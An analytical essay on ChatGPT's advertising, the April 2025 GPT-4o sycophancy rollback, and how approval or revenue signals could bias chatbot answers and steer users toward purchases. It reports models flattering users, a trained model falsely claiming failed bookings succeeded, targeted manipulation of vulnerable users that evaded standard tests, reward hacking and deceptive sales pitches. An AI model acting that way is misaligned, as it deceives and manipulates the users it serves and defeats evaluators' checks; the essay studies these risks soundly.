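Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing ads. Two days later, she argued in an essay in *The New York Times* that OpenAI was repeating mistakes Facebook had made a decade before (Edwards, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, 2026). She didn't object to advertising itself, and accepted that models are expensive to run and that ads can help pay for them (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits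 over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

She said people had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, partly because they believed they were talking to something with "no ulterior agenda". She thought advertising built on this record could manipulate people in ways that are hard to understand or prevent. She also didn't trust OpenAI to keep its promises. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that she compared them with Facebook's early promises to protect users' data, which Facebook gradually weakened. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* says she warned of the risk of repeating social media's central error, optimizing for engagement.

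OpenAI bases its case against this comparison on the principles it published in January, including the pledge on time spent and the promise to keep conversations private from advertisers. But Hitzig argued that such promises tend to weaken once a company depends on the revenue, so repeating them doesn't answer her.

OpenAI has loosened its ad placement rules and moved to charging for clicks, which gives her some support, although neither change alters ChatGPT's answers. Facebook took years to weaken its early promises, so ten months is too short to prove her wrong.

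### How far a chatbot resembles a feed

The comparison is weakest on how each product makes money. A feed can show an ad between posts on any subject, so a second hour of scrolling brings in roughly as much as the first. In ChatGPT, the ad has to suit the conversation. Suppose someone sends 50 messages a week, two of them about things to buy, and OpenAI earns an average of 6 cents from an ad beside each of those two, or 12 cents a week. If ChatGPT led them to send twice as many of the other 48 messages, OpenAI would earn nothing more from ads and would pay for the extra computing. One more shopping question would raise the ad revenue by half.

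Ads therefore give OpenAI less reason than Facebook to prolong conversations in general, and more reason to steer them toward purchases. But ads still give OpenAI a reason to bring people back. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day will probably ask it about laptops when they want to buy one, and the ad system can use past chats to choose the ad. Facebook's shift in focus from time spent to daily visits is therefore a more relevant warning than people scrolling for hours.

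Subscriptions also weaken the comparison, since ads bring in about 4% to 6% of OpenAI's revenue and nearly all of Facebook's. But a company that sells subscriptions wants people to come back too, because daily users are more likely to pay. The need for subscribers could therefore push OpenAI toward the same metrics even if it sold no ads.

A feed selects what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. Part of the damage on Facebook came from parties and publishers who learned what ranked well and wrote more of it. They don't write ChatGPT's answers, so this problem is mostly absent, although some websites adapt their pages to what the model retrieves. But the difference also makes the precedent more worrying, because Facebook could only promote angry posts that people had already written, while a model trained on the wrong metric can write flattering replies or tempting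 offers to continue for everyone who talks to it. ChatGPT could learn to do this if OpenAI trained it on signs of user approval.

Users may not leave even when they notice that a product has got worse. In 2018, many Facebook users told the company that their feeds had got worse, yet daily use mostly went up. A bad chatbot answer about a tax form is easier to recognize than a bad selection of posts, because the user had a task and the answer failed at it. That protects factual and practical answers more than advice about a marriage or a career, where people can't easily tell what a better answer would have been.

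Outside researchers have had some advantages in studying feeds, since many posts are public and showing an account's feed with the newest posts first gives a rough baseline. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses reactions to posts from 21 other pages, including Walmart's and the NFL's, as a reference point for estimating how ranking changes affected news. ChatGPT has no equivalent of the chronological feed, and anyone who didn't save a large set of its answers before February 2026 will find it hard to show how its answers have changed since.

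## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a training signal

In April 2025, more than nine months before ChatGPT showed its first ad, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model at the time, training it partly on signs of user approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls this behaviour sycophancy, which it describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

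OpenAI gave its account in two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, later that week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The case shows that a company can make a chatbot's answers worse by relying on measures of how much people like and use it. Critics expect advertising to influence answers through the same kind of measures, but ChatGPT had no advertisers at the time, so the case is not evidence that ads change answers.

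### How approval became a reward

After a model has learned from text, OpenAI trains it to imitate examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. Which signals OpenAI chooses and how it weights them determine how the finished model behaves.

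The April update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the "primary reward signal" that had been limiting sycophancy.

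A reward signal can lose influence without anyone removing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, describe a user who mockingly asked the updated ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. It replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose an honest reply to that question scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. (OpenAI hasn't published its scores or weights, so these numbers are invented.)

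| Weight on user feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.77** | 0.54 |
| 30% | **0.71** | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.65 | **0.70** |

In this example, the flattering reply scores higher once feedback makes up more than about 43% of the total. Below that point, engineers could raise the weight of feedback and see no harm. Two changes that each looked safe in a separate test could therefore make the flattering reply score higher when combined. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and says each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own.

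In its first post-mortem, OpenAI also blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks about a café can click thumbs-up within seconds, months before learning whether the advice was good.

### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who got the new version seemed to like it.

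OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model and judge whether its manner seems right. A few of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, identify some of those numbers. By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

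The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected. One member told the reporters that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Staff set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, which OpenAI's metrics had missed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but both accounts can be true if staff discussed the problem informally and it never reached the formal record.

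The post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among what an A/B test measures, but it doesn't mention daily return as a reason for choosing HH. It is also impossible to say whether OpenAI would have rejected HH if people had liked it without returning more often. The reporting supports only the conclusion that daily return was one of the metrics in HH's favour when OpenAI overruled its testers.

Whether this was a failure of broad neutrality depends on why OpenAI wanted people to return. A spokeswoman told the reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. But a business that sells subscriptions also needs people to come back, and the reporters describe OpenAI as under enormous pressure to increase the number of people who use and pay for ChatGPT. Return visits measured both usefulness and commercial success, so nobody at OpenAI had to decide to put revenue ahead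 of users.

### What users noticed

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The quick reversal supports the argument that users protect quality by objecting when it falls. However, OpenAI restored a late-March version called GG, and Sam Altman wrote after the withdrawal that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company releases a whole model at once, so an unwanted trait can remain because it comes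 with improvements that users value.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating. In the meantime, some people had spent hours a day with a chatbot that agreed with them. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, but they show that a version people returned to more often wasn't necessarily better for them. OpenAI had already found, in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an association between extended daily use and worse outcomes, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

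A simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests why milder flattery might last longer. The simulated user reasons perfectly from the evidence and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how much. The user soon detects heavy flattery and becomes skeptical, but milder flattery can still make the user increasingly confident in something false. Real people don't reason like this, but the result fits what happened in April, when users rejected HH in a weekend and kept GG for months.

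### Choosing between versions

OpenAI used thumbs-up data to grade replies during post-training, and it used daily return rates to help choose between finished versions. Grading has a much stronger effect, because it can use feedback on huge numbers of replies, while an A/B test between two versions produces a single decision. But an A/B test can also favour traits that nobody measured. If versions that bring people back also tend to talk more about shopping, a company that chooses versions by daily return rates will gradually get a model that talks more about shopping.

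Suppose every version of a model has a commercial lean, meaning how readily it turns a conversation toward buying something. For each release, engineers build two candidates whose leans vary randomly around the current model's. The company keeps the one with the higher daily return, which correlates weakly (0.2) with lean.

Two random draws from a normal distribution differ by 2/√π, or about 1.128 standard deviations, on average. The higher one is half that distance above their midpoint, so the winner's daily return is on average 0.564 standard deviations better than a typical candidate's. Only a fifth of that advantage carries over to the lean:

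expected shift per release = 0.2 × 0.564 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

If the shifts add up, the total after 20 releases is about 2.3 standard deviations. The model would be more commercial than roughly 99% of the candidates the engineers might have built at the start. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so 20 would take about four years at that pace. With five candidates per release instead of two, the average winner is 1.163 standard deviations above a typical candidate, and the total doubles to about 4.7.

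The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each new set of candidates inherits the lean of the last release. If engineers start again from a model that hasn't been through these releases, much of the accumulated shift may disappear.
- Candidates keep varying by the same amount, and the correlation stays at 0.2.
- The A/B test measures daily return accurately. Random error in the test would weaken the effect.

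The correlation is the least certain of these, because 0.2 is only an illustration. It could be positive, because people enjoy being told to buy what they already want, or negative, because unwanted shopping advice is annoying. If it is negative, choosing versions by how many users return each day would make the model less commercial.

Even if all the assumptions hold, 2.3 is only an average. The lean also moves up or down by chance with each release, and after 20 releases these random movements have a standard deviation of about 4.4. The model would end up more commercial than it began about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the company had tossed a coin for each release. An outsider looking at one company's history could hardly tell this drift from chance.

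A direct test for commercial lean would prevent most of this shift. If the company considered only candidates within half a standard deviation of the current model's lean, the expected shift would fall to about 0.01 per release, or 0.2 after 20 releases. Comparing candidates with a fixed early version would be better still, because the total shift could then never exceed the limit. But the company would have to measure the lean to do either. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, even though its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

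### Experiments with training for approval

Researchers had already found in simulations that training on user approval can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations about therapy, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

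In the booking conversations, the booking software failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but still steered people away from booking, which was harder to detect.

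The therapy conversations are more relevant to auditors of a chatbot with ads. In one version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. After training, it scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A chatbot that pushed purchases only on people who were easily persuaded might pass a test of its average commercial bias.

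Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to reward bad behaviour, and they call part of the setup for risky decisions unrealistic. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users gave such feedback, but they didn't test this with real people. The experiment shows how training on approval could lead to targeted manipulation, and the GPT-4o update is evidence that a milder problem did arise in a product with 500 million weekly users.

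Companies have continued to train on user approval since the update. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta describe training a model to predict whether a reply would get a "Love" reaction, then using that prediction as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. In live A/B tests, users gave 28% more of these reactions. The researchers reported reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure, and concluded that developers need to balance the "Love" reward carefully against other goals.

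Cheng and colleagues, cited in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), found that an AI that fully affirmed people's opinions raised their trust in it but made them less willing to repair their relationships with others. OpenAI's answers could therefore have become more flattering since the ads began, even though the trust scores it has reported over that time have been steady.

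### Experiments with training for engagement and sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, on an objective closer to making money than user approval is. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions. Simulated customers chose between competing pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. They did the same with social media posts about news articles and with election messages. Another model then checked the pitches and posts for false claims.

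The table shows results for a training method in which the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain | False claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |
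| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In their summary, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but their detailed results show that the two figures come from different training methods for Llama. One method increased sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%, while the other increased sales by 6.3 points and deception by only 5.7%. The deception figures are also relative increases from a low starting point, so a 14.0% rise means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand.

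False claims nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts but became less common in Llama's, so training for engagement doesn't always make a model less truthful. Still, harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons that used this method, which covered all three tasks and several kinds of harmful content, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, so the company using it would have gained almost nothing from the deception.

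The researchers also asked real people to compare Llama's product descriptions from before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated customers' rate. This supports using the simulation to predict what sells, but it doesn't show that people were responding to the false claims.

These models' task was to sell a product, whereas ChatGPT's is to help its user. The effect might be much weaker if OpenAI added a small commercial reward to several other rewards, as it did with the thumbs-up data. The experiment is most relevant to a company that uses ad revenue as a reward and has nothing to counteract it.

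### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a release. It would block one on its testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and in some cases to let volunteers try new versions early. These changes address what went wrong in April, but the published examples of blocking problems don't include commercial bias. OpenAI could still reject a model for such bias under the Model Spec's ban on pursuing revenue.

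OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign of success. These are sensible aims for a company that wants to avoid the mistakes of social media. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which discourage people from spending more time in ChatGPT.

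But in the same statement OpenAI wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on this measure. Both useful answers and flattery bring people back, so return rates are informative only alongside a separate test of whether the answers are good. OpenAI also argued that its goals match its users' because people who get real help will subscribe "for the long haul".

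Some people who paid for help also wanted the flattery. Futurism reported that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many devoted users were so upset that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers. They may have valued its warmth or writing style more than its praise, and letting adults choose a model respects their wishes. Still, OpenAI had an incentive to offer a more sycophantic model even without advertisers.

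That incentive remained strong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

In his "code red" memo of December 2025, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that these signals include one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A person who worked on that model told them that the feedback had produced a "wow" bump in daily active users. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the data. According to Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s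 Panic Sweats*, he also wanted ChatGPT at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking in which users pick the better of two anonymous replies.

Altman may have been right about the safeguards, since by then OpenAI had tests it had lacked in April. User signals can also reveal real failures, such as a reply that didn't answer the question. But the memo shows that OpenAI still used approval as a guide after the April failure. The company was trying to keep up with Google, and ads can't have been the immediate reason, because Altman postponed work on advertising in the same memo.

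### What advertising adds

Subscriptions already gave OpenAI a reason to please users and keep them coming back, and they still do now that it runs ads. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (April 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets and was struggling with subscriber cancellations.

Ads make return visits from free users more valuable, even from those who will never subscribe. This gives OpenAI more reason to choose models by how often free users return, although it already used daily return rates to choose models before it sold ads.

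Ads also give OpenAI measures that are more closely tied to shopping. If it chose between versions by ad revenue per user, the correlation with commercial lean would probably be well above the 0.2 in the example. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected shift would be 0.28 standard deviations per release, or 5.6 after 20 releases. Flattery and selling could also reinforce each other. OpenAI found that the April update had urged people toward impulsive actions, and similar encouragement could easily lead a student who half wants a new laptop to buy one.

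Ad clicks can also be tied to particular replies more closely than subscription renewals can. OpenAI could use thumbs-up data as a reward because each thumbs-up refers to one reply. A subscription renewal depends on weeks of conversations, so it is a poor guide to which replies led to it. An ad click, like a thumbs-up, comes just after a particular reply, and OpenAI's software could record the two together. Ads therefore produce a revenue signal that would be technically easy to use in post-training, while subscriptions mostly don't.

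There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used ad clicks this way, and doing so to increase revenue would break its commitment to optimize for user benefit. The danger is that someone could propose it as a way to benefit users. OpenAI has argued that a click on an ad can indicate that the ad helped the user, and it added thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's training because it believed approval indicated a helpful answer.

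## Sponsored questions and shopping results: steering conversations toward purchases

A model that had learned from ad clicks could steer users toward questions that can earn ad revenue, even though each of its answers may be accurate and fair. It could do this without praising any product, by ending more of its answers with an offer to compare some. Suggested questions and product cards can steer users in the same way.

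Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that his lower back hurts every morning. It suggests that he keep moving, try gentle stretches and check whether his mattress sags, and it lists the symptoms that a doctor should look at. The answer could reasonably end with an offer to put together a ten-minute exercise routine or to compare mattresses for people with back pain. He may never see anything for sale if he chooses the exercises, but if he chooses the mattresses, ChatGPT can show him several with prices, and there may be an ad below them.

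OpenAI's ad placement rules strengthen this incentive. The company keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, so the man's complaint about his back should earn it no ad revenue. But if the ad system treats a mattress comparison as ordinary shopping, the offer has moved him from a topic where OpenAI can't sell ads to one where it can.

In the notation used earlier, each answer is *f*(*q*, *s*), and *f* does not depend on any advertiser's bid. But *q* includes the conversation so far, so each answer affects the next question. A tester who checked the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Steering is compatible with narrow neutrality but violates broad neutrality if the provider prefers the mattress offer because it earns more.

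Even a little steering could substantially increase the share of conversations about shopping, because that share is small. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* cites 2025 research by Chatterji and colleagues, in which only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involved products that people can buy. OpenAI's claim that 20% of users show commercial intent is compatible with this, because each user has many conversations. If steering turned one in a hundred of the other conversations toward products, the share would rise from 2.1% to about 3.1%, an increase of nearly half.

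### Perplexity's sponsored questions

Perplexity, a search company whose AI model answers questions with links to its sources, sold this kind of suggestion openly. It lists related questions under each answer, and in November 2024 it began letting brands in the United States sponsor one of them. The job site Indeed and the grocer Whole Foods Market were among the first sponsors. The brand paid for a labelled question, and Perplexity's model wrote the answer when a user clicked it. Perplexity said sponsors could not write or edit these answers.

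A mattress company could therefore pay to suggest a question about mattresses to the man with back pain. Even if the answer recommended a competitor, the company would have turned the conversation to mattresses. The wording of the question could help it further. "How does memory foam relieve back pain?" presupposes that memory foam does, and a model that answers the question as asked may never mention the exercises.

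Perplexity's ads earned only about $20,000 in the last quarter of 2024, according to the trade magazine Adweek. They ran for only about half of that quarter and had few sponsors, so the figure doesn't show whether people disliked the sponsored questions. Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was phasing ads out and that its executives feared ads would make users doubt the answers.

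That explanation makes Perplexity look good, and a company gives up little by abandoning such a small business, but the fear is plausible. Users who see the label on a sponsored question know that somebody paid to change the subject and may wonder what else payment has influenced, whereas an unlabelled offer at the end of an answer gives them no reason to wonder. Perplexity also launched a free shopping feature with payment through PayPal, according to MediaPost, so it may still benefit from conversations that lead to purchases.

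### ChatGPT's shopping results

ChatGPT also displays products that aren't ads. When a question suggests that someone wants to shop, ChatGPT can show several products with pictures, prices and review summaries. A user who selects one may then see a list of shops that sell it.

According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT picks products using the question, the user's saved preferences, data from shops and other providers, and what the model wrote before searching. It ranks shops by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop makes the product or is its main seller. The page doesn't list payment as a factor. The order matters because the price users see at first is usually from the first shop listed, which may not be the cheapest.

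OpenAI had a financial interest in shopping before it sold any ads. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy products inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a fee on each sale. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, described the feature as a big step toward making money from 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing.

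Product results can steer people even if the ranking is fair, because their influence also depends on when they appear. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how strongly a question must suggest shopping before products are shown. Suppose the software gives each question a shopping score from 0 to 1 and shows products above 0.6, and the question about back pain scores 0.45. If OpenAI lowered the threshold to 0.4, the man would see mattresses next to his stretches. No shop would have paid for this, and the best mattress might still be ranked first.

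Ads don't always give OpenAI a reason to show more free shopping results. As on Google, someone who finds a good product in the free results has less need for the ad below them. A company that cared only about ad clicks might steer people toward shopping and then show them poor product results.

### The November 2026 edit

In November 2026 OpenAI rewrote part of the help page. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* compared the two versions and called the change substantial. The table shows the wording before and after the edit.

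| Subject | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Results "are not ads" | Results "are not ads" |
| Independence | "selected independently by ChatGPT" | Removed |
| Partnerships | Not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships" | Removed |
| When products appear | When ChatGPT "perceives" a product to be relevant | The same condition, but ChatGPT "may select or surface" products "for you to buy" |
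| What users can do next | Follow links to "learn more or purchase" | See "available ways to purchase" |
| Factors used to choose products and rank shops | Listed | Same list |

AdExchanger offered what it called the cynical take, that OpenAI is leaving room for marketing partnerships to influence recommendations outside its official ads. Neither AdExchanger nor Search Engine Roundtable reported an explanation from OpenAI.

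The new wording does not prove that the rankings changed. OpenAI may have removed the old sentence because it was too broad to be strictly true. According to OpenAI, Target, Sephora, Best Buy, Lowe's, Wayfair and other large retailers have connected their product data to ChatGPT, and products from Shopify's merchants are included automatically. If good data makes a shop's products easier for ChatGPT to find, these partnerships influence the results even though nobody has paid for a place in them.

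Some evidence of such an effect predates the edit. Search Engine Journal described a report in which the ten most referenced shops' share of ChatGPT's product references rose from 22.5% to 41.8%, while the number of different shops fell from 13,524 to 10,607. The report suggested that ChatGPT draws on fewer shops when it uses product feeds, the data files that shops supply, than when it searches the web. That would favour large shops with well-kept data, but it isn't evidence that they paid.

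The promise about partnerships may also be a recent addition to the page. PPC Land's *How ChatGPT product results are selected, displayed and ranked* quoted an earlier version of the page, which said ChatGPT selected the results "independently", and the quoted words don't mention partnerships.

If OpenAI removed the old sentence only because partners supply data, it could have added a narrower promise that no shop can pay for better placement. The page has no such promise, which weakens this innocent explanation. Payment is missing from the list of factors, but OpenAI doesn't say that the list is complete. The company's general promise that ads do not influence answers still stands, but a partnership need not involve an ad.

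Comparing retailers that have deals with OpenAI to those that don't would not show whether advertising affects shopping results. Best Buy, Lowe's and Wayfair supply product data and were also among the first companies to test Sponsored Agents, according to TuttoAndroid's *OpenAI lancia gli Sponsored Agents* (2026). If their products appear often, the reason could be their data, their popularity or their advertising. As with the mutual funds in the magazines, a more informative test would be whether a retailer's products appear more often after it starts to advertise, while its data stays the same.

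Amazon's case suggests that buying ads doesn't automatically bring better treatment in ChatGPT's answers. Amazon advertises in ChatGPT and sells some of its ad space through Amazon's own software, but blocks OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that read web pages. Digiday's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* reports that ChatGPT sends shoppers to Amazon's search results instead of individual product pages and gets price and discount information from other sites. But this is only one company, and Amazon may like the arrangement because it can show those shoppers its own ads.

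### Business Agents

OpenAI has also begun to host conversations for sellers. *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 10 November 2026) announced that businesses could claim a profile, manage their information and see how people engage with them. Some can also publish a Business Agent, a chatbot that talks to customers on their behalf. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026) described an early version of the setup, in which OpenAI builds a profile of the business from its website and the business then adds instructions, product feeds and an optional form to collect customers' details.

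A user can reach a business's agent in ChatGPT without clicking an ad. If ChatGPT mentions a mattress shop in an answer, the user can open the shop's profile and start talking to its agent, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT*. The shop can also pay for an ad that leads to the agent, which OpenAI then calls a Sponsored Business Agent. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president of monetization, said the agent behind the free and paid routes "should be the same", according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*. The agents were at first limited to the United States, but Search Engine Roundtable reports that OpenAI has since opened them to businesses in other countries.

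*OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI began testing the paid version, it described these chats as distinct from ChatGPT's "independent answers" and separate from the user's original conversation. The separation is therefore between two conversations. Within the seller's conversation, the influence is direct and intended, because the model writes its replies under a company's instructions.

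Nobody has paid for the free agent's replies, but a seller has shaped them, so they are neither ads in the usual sense nor purely organic answers. Someone who has learned to look for the word "Sponsored" may assume that everything without it is independent advice. OpenAI labels the free agent's chat separately, which should help if users understand what the label means.

The agent may be honest and still narrow the conversation. If the man asks the mattress shop's agent what would help his back, it can compare firmness, sizes and prices from the shop's product feed, but it has little reason to bring up stretching. In another example TuttoAndroid describes, a user goes from a conversation about a dripping tap to booking a local tradesperson through Angi, a home services company. Many people would be glad of the booking, but some of them could have replaced a washer themselves.

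Sellers hope that conversations with chatbots will lead to more purchases. Shomair described customers who compare size, colour and price and then look at related products, which could lead to larger orders. Angi says people who use its own assistant are three times as likely to ask for a quote as those who browse its site in the usual way. That doesn't show that the assistant persuades anyone, because people who are ready to hire someone may be more willing to talk to it.

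OpenAI controls the agents. Businesses can't bring their own, and they see common themes from the conversations but not the transcripts. This protects users' privacy and gives OpenAI a chance to stop an agent from lying. It also gives OpenAI a record of how people talk before a purchase, in addition to the data on clicks and sales it already collects.

Shomair also said that having a profile or an agent should not affect how often ChatGPT recommends a business, because the core product has to "maintain objectivity". He added that the information a business supplies could help ChatGPT mention it in more relevant conversations. These statements are consistent if the information affects only which conversations a business is relevant to, and not how highly ChatGPT rates it, but outsiders would find this hard to check. The profiles and agents are free for now, and Shomair didn't rule out charging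 for them later. If businesses start paying, and can see on OpenAI's dashboard how often ChatGPT mentions their websites, they will probably complain when the number falls.

### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft put ads closer to the model's text than OpenAI does. When Google announced ad tests in AI Mode in 2025, it said ads could appear below or within a response. It has since tested letting retailers offer a discount to people who seem ready to buy. Google also announced business agents before OpenAI did. In 2024 Microsoft introduced a model-written sentence that explains how an ad in Copilot relates to the conversation. That sentence can make a change of subject seem natural. For example, if a user has been discussing back pain, Copilot could mention it to introduce a mattress ad.

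Testers could also compare Google's AI Mode with Gemini, the company's separate chatbot. In February 2026 Google was still denying any wish to put ads in Gemini, according to The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*. If AI Mode suggested products after ordinary questions much more often than Gemini did, advertising would be one possible reason. Another would be that people shop through search engines more often than through chatbots. To rule that out, testers would have to ask both the same questions.

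### Telling help from steering

Some people want help buying things, and a chatbot that never mentioned products would serve them badly. If the man's mattress is 15 years old and sags in the middle, comparing new ones may be the most useful thing ChatGPT can do for him. OpenAI has also worked on making ChatGPT's shopping advice more accurate. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's shopping research feature, which compares products in detail, got 52% of products right when a request had several conditions, compared with 37% for ordinary ChatGPT search. OpenAI describes the feature's results as organic and says it aims to make the right products easier to find.

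Counting all the product suggestions in ChatGPT would therefore mix up help and steering. A better measure leaves out everyone who asked about buying something:

steering rate = (non-commercial questions followed by a commercial suggestion) ÷ (all non-commercial questions)

A commercial suggestion could be a product card, a suggested question about products or an offer to compare them. Testers should classify each question as commercial or not before they see the answer, because an answer full of products could make the question look commercial. They would also need to ask the chatbot the same questions before and after it began to carry ads.

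If the rate rose from 4% before ads to 7% afterwards, some of the increase might have happened anyway, as chatbots in general got better at finding products. A rise from 4% to 5% at similar assistants without ads over the same period would account for one of the three percentage points, and ads would be a plausible cause of the other two. Testers would need many questions to detect a small change, about 6,700 from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5% at the usual level of statistical significance.

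Comparing answers from just before and after ads began would also miss any effect of OpenAI's earlier interest in purchases, since the company introduced Instant Checkout more than four months before the first ads. Testers would need answers from before September 2025 to measure the effect of its whole move into shopping, and answers from just before February 2026 to measure what ads added.

A higher steering rate could still mean better help if the new suggestions were good. To find out, testers could show physiotherapists the man's question and several possible next steps, without revealing which one the chatbot chose, and ask which would help him most. If offers of mattresses had become more common while the physiotherapists still preferred the exercises, the chatbot would be steering him.

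## Laboratory tests of models with a commercial interest

Researchers can no longer test ChatGPT as it was before OpenAI had a stake in shopping, so they have given models a commercial interest in the laboratory and recorded the models' behavior. The flight experiment mentioned in the first section, from *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

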